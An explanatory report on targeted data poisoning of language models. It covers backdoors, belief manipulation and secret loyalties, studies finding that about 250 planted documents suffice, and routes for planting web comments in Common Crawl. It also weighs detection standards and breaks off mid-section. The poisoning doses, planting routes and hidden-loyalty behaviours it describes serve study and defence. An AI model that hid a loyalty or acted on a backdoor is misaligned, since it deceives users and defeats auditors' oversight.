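# Targeted poisoning of AI training data and the standards that could detect it

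## What targeted poisoning is and where it could be caught

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of material in an AI system's training data to change how the system behaves. It is targeted when the attacker wants a particular behaviour on particular inputs and no change elsewhere. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its product, or a government might want it to repeat a false account of a war. Either could do this without breaking into the chatbot's servers. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, stresses that the attacker only has to reach what the model learns from, and that the model may seem to work normally afterwards.

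Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, face this risk because they train on far more text than anyone could read, much of it from the open web. Whether anyone would notice a planted text depends a good deal on the stage at which it was added.

### How a language model is made, and who can add text

A developer begins by collecting text. Programs called crawlers fetch huge numbers of web pages, and the developer adds collections such as Wikipedia, discussion forums and public computer code. Almost anybody can contribute at this stage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, remark that anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or put whatever they like on their own website. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST (2025)), describes many such collections as lists of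 links to files on other people's servers. A file can change after the list is made and before a developer downloads it. One remedy is for the publisher to include a cryptographic hash for each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file has changed.

The next step is filtering, in which software discards duplicates, spam and poor text to produce the corpus. Outsiders cannot add anything at this step, but if they learn how the filter works, they can write text that passes it. An employee could also secretly replace a good filter with a bad one. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, therefore recommends that developers guard the filters as closely as the data. Hershkovitz warns that cleaning the data may even help an attacker by removing the small irregularities that would have exposed a planted document.

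In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in each document (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). After each batch, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. These adjustments build whatever pattern the planted documents contain into the weights, so an attacker doesn't need to add any text at this stage. Afterwards, the effect of those documents is mixed with the effect of all the others in the same weights.

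A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. To turn it into a good one, the developer post-trains it on example conversations, written by people or by other models, and then on judgements about which of several answers is better. This data is mostly private and far smaller than the pretraining data, so fewer people have access to it. Employees and outside contractors do, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that an adversary might infiltrate the contractors. Users also have some influence if the developer uses their thumbs-up ratings in training. If a developer uses one model to write training text for the next, the newer model may inherit the older one's flaws.

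Researchers disagree about how carefully developers check post-training data, and neither side has measurements. Zhang and colleagues describe the data as heavily curated and often verified by hand. Banerjee and Aarne think it probably gets less scrutiny than web text, because companies expect attacks from outside and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

A model's weights stop changing when it is released. User messages and the material the chatbot looks up do not alter them unless the developer saves the conversations for a later round of training. Someone with access could still swap the approved weights for a poisoned copy, but signed fingerprints of the weights would reveal the swap. A firm that builds its product on another company's model also inherits any poison already in it.

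### Backdoor, belief manipulation and secret loyalty

Suppose Tarrow, an imaginary bicycle helmet maker, wants to profit from a chatbot that millions of people ask about shopping and household matters.

Tarrow might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger could be an odd phrase that Tarrow prints on its vouchers. A customer who types the phrase with a question about helmets reads that rival brands crack in the cold, while everybody else gets sound advice. A trigger can also be the context in which the model is used. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that introduces security flaws only when the surrounding files suggest it is working for the US government.

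Belief manipulation, a term from Zhang and colleagues, is poisoning that makes a model prefer one product to another or state a chosen falsehood. In Tarrow's case, the model would say that Tarrow's helmet is the safest when asked to compare helmets, and that the company has never recalled one when asked about recalls. Because this kind of poisoning needs no trigger, it affects every user who raises the topic, including users Tarrow never thought about.

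A secret loyalty is a disposition to serve someone's interests while appearing neutral. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls that someone the principal, and its definition requires that operators, auditors and users do not know of the loyalty. A chatbot loyal to Tarrow would do more than praise helmets. It might draft a school's cycling policy with a purchasing rule that only Tarrow's models satisfy, or leave out complaints about Tarrow when summarising complaints for a consumer magazine. It would deny favouring any manufacturer if asked.

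Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give a more exact definition for loyalties that operate only in certain circumstances. Let A be the principal and c the activation condition, the circumstance that brings the loyalty out. Their definition amounts to a pair of comparisons between the poisoned model and a clean one:

P(output favours A, given c) is higher in the poisoned model than in the clean model.

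P(output favours A, without c) is about the same in both.

They also require that someone installed the loyalty before release, that the model does not reveal it, and that it does harm when active. To confirm such a loyalty through these comparisons, a tester would need the identity of A, the condition c, and a clean version of the model to compare with the suspect one, but an outside tester will often have none of these.

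The forms have no sharp boundaries between them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, places secret loyalties on two scales according to how widely the behaviour activates and how freely the model chooses what to do. Tarrow's voucher phrase is at the narrow end of both, with one trigger and one response. The biased purchasing rule is much further along, since Tarrow never specified it and the model inferred what would benefit the company. Belief manipulation fits less neatly because it is always active but confined to one topic. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for the far end, where models scheme for a principal across many situations without a trigger. They judged that models of the time could not yet do this, but that models in the near future might.

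### Sabotage, prompt injection and live search

Someone who only wants to damage a model can poison it indiscriminately. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, because the scores fall sharply. If a competitor spoiled the chatbot's answers on every subject, the developer would see the drop in its routine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Targeted poisoning leaves the scores roughly unchanged. Hershkovitz describes a poisoned model that passes every quality check and receives full certification because nothing in the checks triggers the planted behaviour.

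NIST uses "targeted" for attacks that change a model's output on a few chosen inputs and lists backdoors separately, whereas Hershkovitz counts backdoors as targeted attacks. The broader definition is more convenient for discussing detection, because benchmarks miss every type of attack it covers for the same reason.

Prompt injection happens after training. Someone hides an instruction in text that the model will read while it works. For example, a web page about cycling might contain an instruction in invisible type to recommend Tarrow, and a chatbot that opens the page may follow it. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it can affect only users whose chatbot opens that page.

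Live search is harder to tell apart from poisoning. Many chatbots search the web before answering and summarise what they find, so if Tarrow floods the web with fake reviews, a chatbot may repeat them simply because they appeared in its search results. Hershkovitz treats manipulating such retrieval systems as a kind of data poisoning, while NIST groups it with prompt injection. The same pages, such as those from the Russian-linked Pravda network, may also reach a chatbot through either its training data or a search.

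A rough way to tell whether a falsehood came from search or from the model's weights is to turn search off and ask again. If the model repeats the falsehood, it is probably in the weights; otherwise it probably came from search. The developer can block a retrieved page by its address, but methods for removing a falsehood from the weights remain expensive and immature.

### Where poisoning could show

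A planted text leaves traces in four places, and a different kind of standard reaches each of them.

| Place | Kind of standard | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The record of sources | Training-data disclosure | A truthful account of what the developer collected, where and when |
| The documents | Data inspection | The corpus itself, or a means of searching it |
| The model's answers | Black-box test | Permission to put questions to the model |
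| The model's weights | White-box test | The weights, or supervised access to them |

Specialists call the record of sources provenance. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the address and time of collection for web text, the name of the model that generated any artificial text, and every later change to the data. An investigator who learns that a website was compromised can then check whether its pages went into the training data. The record would not help an investigator find a paragraph planted on a legitimate site such as Wikipedia, because the entry would correctly list Wikipedia as the source whether or not the text was poisoned. An insider who planted the text might also be able to edit the record, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne ask for storage that no employee can alter alone. NIST observed in 2025 that few developers publish key details of their sources, so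 outsiders seldom have such a record to check.

Inspecting the documents for the poison itself is hard because there are so many of them. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents, which Banerjee and Aarne put at about 287,000 tokens, can be enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poison, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the corpus. This calculation favours the filter in two ways. It assumes no false alarms, but if the filter wrongly discarded one token in a thousand, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens of good text. It also assumes that poison slips through by chance, but an attacker who knows the filter can write documents that it will pass, and then doesn't need to supply the extra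 poison. The calculation may also favour the attacker, because it applies a result from models of up to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to one with 5 trillion, and nobody has tested whether the result holds at that size.

Black-box tests need the least access, and anyone who can use a chatbot can run a simple one. They suit behaviour that is always present. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias the easiest kind of subversion to detect, because evaluators can keep asking about sensitive topics until a pattern emerges, though people will disagree about what counts as neutral. Such questioning is much less likely to catch a false answer about one company's helmet recall, which is just as constant, because evaluators would have no reason to ask about it. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that anyone planted it, since models pick up accidental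 errors too.

White-box tests examine a model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. According to Banerjee and Aarne, they often find backdoors that questioning the model misses. Their record is uneven across types of system, however. NIST reports that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that looser triggers defined by meaning would cause problems for these defences. NIST also cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature the model learned naturally from its data, so a tester has to decide in advance what sort of thing to look for.

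### What the planter knows and the tester does not

In every kind of test, Tarrow knows the voucher phrase, the topic and the beneficiary, while the tester may know only that poisoning is possible. The tester has no realistic chance of guessing the phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of just three tokens, and a trigger can be longer or can be a situation with no fixed wording.

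Lamerton and Roger make the imbalance explicit by grading auditors according to what they know. At the lowest level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the next, the auditor also knows that these can include secret loyalties. At higher levels, the auditor knows the activation condition or the name of the principal, and at the top level, both. A real tester starts near the bottom, and giving the tester documents or a record of sources, as a standard might require, is in effect an attempt to raise that level.

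A secret loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular, which the ICML position paper calls a foothold for defence. A tester can list plausible beneficiaries and ask questions that bear on their interests. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* names foreign powers, company insiders and misaligned AI systems (systems with aims that their developers did not intend) among the possible attackers. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and doubt that poisoning would be worthwhile for someone who only wanted money, so on their view Tarrow would be an unusual culprit. Zhang and colleagues, however, include promoting a product among the possible goals. If the beneficiaries of greatest concern are governments and the heads of AI companies, the list is short enough to work through. For belief manipulation on a minor topic there is no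 such list, so the tester would have to find the right question by chance.

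## The experiments that poisoned models with 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data generally measured the poison as a share of the corpus. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker poison 0.1 per cent of the corpus. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more documents as models grow. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed share, the largest models would be the safest, because hardly anyone could plant that many documents.

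In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to expect the opposite, concluding that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. When a model and its corpus grow together, the extra clean text might dilute the poison, while the extra parameters might help the model learn it. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which effect would be larger, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

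Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the number of poisoned documents determined whether an attack worked, and that the number needed hardly changed as models and training corpora grew. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. Under that rule, larger models get more clean text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean text, so they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount.

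The experiments covered eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, the team trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. They ran each of these setups with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the documents, for a total of 72 models.

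The planted backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the phrase and random tokens, and a model learns the backdoor by picking up this pattern. It would not help Tarrow, the imaginary helmet maker, but Anthropic suggests that someone might put such a phrase on a website to stop chatbots from reading the site.

The team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would not show at that stage, because a pretrained model will continue almost any text, harmful or not, so there are no refusals for the trigger to override.

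### Perplexity and the threshold of 50

The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing each time among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one.

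Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably degraded by then. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 50 in the smallest model and about 30 in the others. In models poisoned with 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every size, so the exact cut-off, which is a matter of judgement, makes little difference to the results.

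| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the corpus taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% | Increase in perplexity late in training, with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 | 400 to 500 |

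The shares follow from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens. Multiplied by 250, that is 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 divided by 260 billion is 0.00016 per cent. (Banerjee and Aarne's lower estimate of 287,000 tokens would make the share smaller still.)

The smallest model showed the weakest effect, even though poison made up about 22 times as much of its corpus as of the largest model's. If the share of poison mattered most, the smallest model should have shown the strongest effect. With 500 documents, the effects were hard to tell apart by model size, and all four models finished with an increase of between 355 and 460.

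Poisoning with 100 documents failed at every model size. The lowest number that worked was 250, but the team tested nothing in between, so the true minimum could be smaller. Anthropic's charts show that in the successful runs, the output began to break down after the model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text had little effect on that number.

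### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Full pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developer publishes versions saved during training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that switches its writing from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often.

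The team also took versions of the models saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end, and trained each on several batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All of them learned the backdoor within four batches, however much clean text they had already trained on. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that models needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The team suspects that the number of weight updates matters as well as the number of examples. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison.

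Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack's success still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, behaved similarly. In the language-switching version of the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes.

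To describe the weak effect of clean data, the team fitted formulas to their results. For Llama the formula was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and n has less and less influence. To keep the same success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / ln(1/0.86) more poisoned examples, which is about 3.4. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is best read as a summary of the range they tested.

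Training settings made a much larger difference than clean data did. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. When the team cut it to a sixteenth of its highest value, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90.

### Why clean text does not drown out the poison

A plausible explanation is that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so the model learns what should follow it almost entirely from the poisoned documents. This would make the number of poisoned documents matter more than their share of the training data.

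If that is right, the result may not carry over to belief manipulation. Suppose Tarrow planted pages denying that it had ever recalled a helmet. The corpus would also contain genuine news reports of the recall, which would train the model toward the opposite belief. The balance between true and false documents on that topic might then matter a good deal, even if the size of the rest of the corpus did not. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their experiments do not show whether it would.

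Clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 600 requests to name a bird. Each request included the name Michael, and each answer was a bird name that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. Trained on these alone, the model answered general questions from "Michael" in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other people, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael but stayed low for other names.

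Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poison cannot learn whether the odd answers go with the name or with the task of naming birds, because the two always occur together. Clean examples separate them by including one without the other. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may therefore miss a backdoor that the same data would plant in a larger mixture.

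The number of poisoned examples still mattered. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, produced the old-fashioned manner 77.3 per cent of the time when trained on 600 of them and 7.7 per cent of the time when trained on 100, although the total amount of training was the same. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied attacks by the model's own publisher. Over 161 fine-tuning runs, they likewise found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the training data, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

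### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Souly and colleagues only pretrained the 72 models, whereas a developer would go on to turn them into assistants. They also continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poison had been spread through the training data, but the team could not explain the pattern from three cases. Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more effectively. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of harmless examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

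They also tried a simple imitation of safety training, in which the models learned to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German and chose training examples to counter it. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted would find it harder to choose effective examples.

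According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' earlier backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, but most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not. Souly and colleagues list survival through realistic post-training and more complex behaviours among the questions their own work leaves open. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how far the pattern extends beyond 13 billion parameters.

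Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor can survive post-training and whether it can produce complex behavior. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then post-trained them on only clean data to act as agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

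When poison made up 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests. On a single attempt it did so about half the time. The trigger here was one that can occur naturally in a folder name. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate over 32 attempts was 10.5 per cent. Post-training barely weakened the folder-name backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. Success rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one, which fits what Bowen and colleagues concluded.

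But that dose amounted to roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, they recorded no successes in any of five runs. The comparison with the earlier result is not quite fair, because their 250 documents averaged only about 200 tokens each, or about 50,000 in total, an eighth of the amount that Souly and colleagues used. A run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is closer to that amount. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare trigger ran the command for 1.4 per cent of requests.

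Similar amounts of poison reliably produced gibberish in one set of experiments but almost never produced a harmful command in another. The most likely explanation is that complicated behaviour that has to survive post-training needs more poison. It is uncertain whether the larger number of poisoned documents would also stay constant as models grow. Each of the low-dose runs used a single seed, and different seeds gave very different results in the main experiments.

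### When the poison rate does matter

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, reached a conclusion that at first seems to contradict all this. They pretrained pairs of models that were alike except that one had a share ε of poison in its data. They then compared the perplexity of the two on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

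The loss of quality, Δ, grew with the poisoned share of the corpus, ε, following a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues proved that a would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which they tentatively attribute to rare examples that carry an unusual amount of information.

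The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Halder and colleagues measured average performance on clean text and did not look for a backdoor. Every document in the corpus affects that average, so the effect of poison is roughly proportional to its share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues measured what the model writes after a phrase that appeared only in the poisoned documents.

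A small share of poisoned data can therefore plant a backdoor while barely affecting general quality. If a were 1, for example, reducing the poison from 0.1 to 0.00016 per cent of the corpus would reduce the loss of quality about 600-fold. Halder and colleagues used larger poison rates than the backdoor experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a developer would be very unlikely to notice so small a change in ordinary measurements.

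### What could have exposed the poison

Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. Souly and colleagues report that a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 per cent if poisoned and 58.3 per cent if clean.

A tester who tried a phrase close to the trigger would usually have seen an ordinary refusal. One of the poisoned Llama models complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger, but it behaved normally 93 per cent of the time when the request included a similar phrase instead.

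The best time to test depends on the behaviour. While Pythia was learning its backdoor, it sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but further clean training removed this behaviour. Testing versions saved during pretraining might therefore catch something that testing the finished model would miss. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on agents, the backdoor was easier to detect later. With the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command for 0.4 per cent of requests after pretraining and 13.1 per cent after the first stage of post-training, because only then had it learned the format in which agents receive requests. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, which can be done without knowing the trigger.

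An inspector who knew the gibberish backdoor's trigger phrase could have found every poisoned document by searching the corpus for it. Reading a random sample would probably have missed them. The random tokens also look strange enough for a filter to detect, but the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose, which would not have stood out in this way. A developer's published list of sources would have been even less useful if it described the corpus by percentages, since the poison's share of 0.00016 per cent would be rounded to zero.

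Souly and colleagues think it helps the defender that the attacker must choose the documents first and cannot change them once the developer has collected them. The developer can then examine the data and the model for as long as it likes. Anthropic doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main difficulty. Someone who could guarantee that a single page would enter the corpus could make that page longer, so the harder task is getting any page in.

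## Planted web comments and the route into training data

Researchers have known since 2023 of at least two ways to insert material into training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that 60 dollars would buy enough expired web domains to control 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large training collections, because the collections' published lists still pointed to those domains. They also estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in the snapshots that developers download, even if editors soon reversed the edits on the live site.

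Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus. It supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published corpus, while 97 per cent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could get text into the Common Crawl portion through the comment sections of ordinary websites. Tarrow, the imaginary helmet maker, would do this by posting praise of its helmets under other people's articles about cycling.

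### How many comments would reach the corpus

A planted comment reaches the corpus only if the page accepts comments, the comment is still there once software has turned the page into plain text, and the page then passes the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues call their way of estimating this HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

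For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. For the second, they replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with short questions and answers of their own. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, which can remove menus, sidebars and footers, and 71.9 per cent of the planted comments remained.

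For the third, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about such things as length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. A check for English text passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a program that scores the quality of writing passed 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together that is 5.5 per cent, so

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

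The filters discarded most of the pages, but the planted text was not the main reason. With their original comments, 7.2 per cent of the pages would have passed, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from the pages with planted comments significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a few dozen words under a long article hardly affect the score.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) drawn at random from the crawl. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section, so the attacker would need to post about 6,500 comments.

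The attack is harder than the formula suggests. Graf and colleagues counted a page as injectable if it had a comment section, even if strangers could not post there. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, they found that only 84,429, or 23 per cent, let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to such pages would have to search more than 800,000 crawled pages instead of 190,000, if these pages pass the filters as often as the rest. The formula also omits the chance that a spam filter blocks the comment, that the site owner deletes it, or that Common Crawl never returns to the page after it is posted.

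Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13 per cent, someone would have to get a comment onto every page in the crawl that has a comment section, and each page would contain only a few dozen planted words.

### Other corpora, other filters

All these figures come from one set of tools, and other tools can keep different pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) put the same web pages through three popular text extractors and then through identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39 per cent passed with more than one. The corpora DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC each use a different one of the three, so a comment that reaches one corpus might well be missing from another. AI companies may also run their own crawlers and filters,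 which outsiders cannot examine.

Graf and colleagues posted comments on a private copy of WordPress, the software behind 85 per cent of the pages with comments, and confirmed that the text appeared in the extracted output. They did not post on real websites because that could have harmed the sites and their users. There is some evidence that propaganda on the live web reaches the archive. The audit in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl, although the network publishes on its own sites and does not need comment sections.

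### Why advertisements fail and rewriting only partly helps

Advertising networks also place outsiders' text on other people's websites, and Graf and colleagues tested that route for comparison. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. They found only an empty placeholder in 92.9 per cent of the slots. A visitor's browser fills the slot by running a script, but Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts.

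Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 of the pages with scripts switched on. Three-quarters of the ad slots then held an iframe, a separate page displayed inside the first, and browser security rules keep its contents out of the main page's text. Another 5.6 per cent added text to the main page, but this was automatic topic links from Google or stray computer code rather than text written by advertisers. The test left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a site's own staff insert. Tarrow could still pay a cycling magazine to print its claims, but it would need a separate deal with each publisher.

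Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase 257 to 310 pages for each of four kinds of planted text.

| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the preceding text | 1.0% |
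| A trigger that unlocks harmful answers | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

The harmful answers in the third row survived in 70 per cent of cases, but without the trigger they do not form a backdoor. Paraphrasing preserves a passage's meaning but drops meaningless strings. Rewriting would therefore remove nearly all poison of the kind Souly and colleagues planted, but would leave about two-thirds of Tarrow's claims in place. It could also make those claims harder to trace, because an inspector who searched the finished corpus for the wording of a known comment would not find it. To trace them, the developer would need to have kept the original pages as well.

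### The effect on trained models

Planted text that reaches the corpus may not affect the model, so Graf and colleagues also trained models on such text. They used three pairs of rival companies from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio.

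For each test question, the team compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the first company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the answer favouring the first company was more probable. Models trained on clean data scored between 51 and 57 per cent. The table gives the rise in that score, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. Post-training used only unpoisoned example conversations.

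| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before post-training | 0.001%, after | 0.1% poison, before post-training | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the planted text clearly changed the models' preferences. At the higher poison rate, the shift was about the same at every model size, while at the lower rate it was larger in larger models. Post-training removed most of the shift at the higher rate. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the largest kept 14 per cent, with its shift falling from 19.0 points to 2.6. At the lower rate, only the two largest models lost most of their shift, and the three smaller ones kept 60 to 66 per cent.

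These results are for text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Plain questions and answers without labels look more like real comments. At the higher rate, they shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training, but the effect was gone afterwards (−0.3 points).

Graf and colleagues give no margins of error, so the remaining 2.6 points may be partly noise. They also compared probabilities rather than written answers, so it is unclear whether users would see a difference. By the standard sample-size formula, even a tester who knew which two companies to ask about would need roughly 5,800 independent comparisons on the suspect model, and as many on a clean one, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting so small a shift. A preference that weak would probably be worth little to Tarrow.

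The lower poison rate is also relevant to whether the number of poisoned documents still matters more than their share when the rest of the corpus discusses the same subject, as it does with Boeing and Airbus. At a fixed rate, larger models train on more text and therefore more poison, which may be why the shift grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points.

Results are mixed when comparing models that trained on similar amounts of poison. The 65-million-parameter model, poisoned at a rate of 0.01 per cent, trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model, poisoned at 0.001 per cent, trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, despite training on eleven times as much clean text. This suggests that the number of poisoned tokens matters for preferences too. But the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points on about 600,000 poisoned tokens,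 while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 points on about 520,000, so the extra clean text may have somewhat weakened the poison's effect.

### Whether 250 comments would be enough

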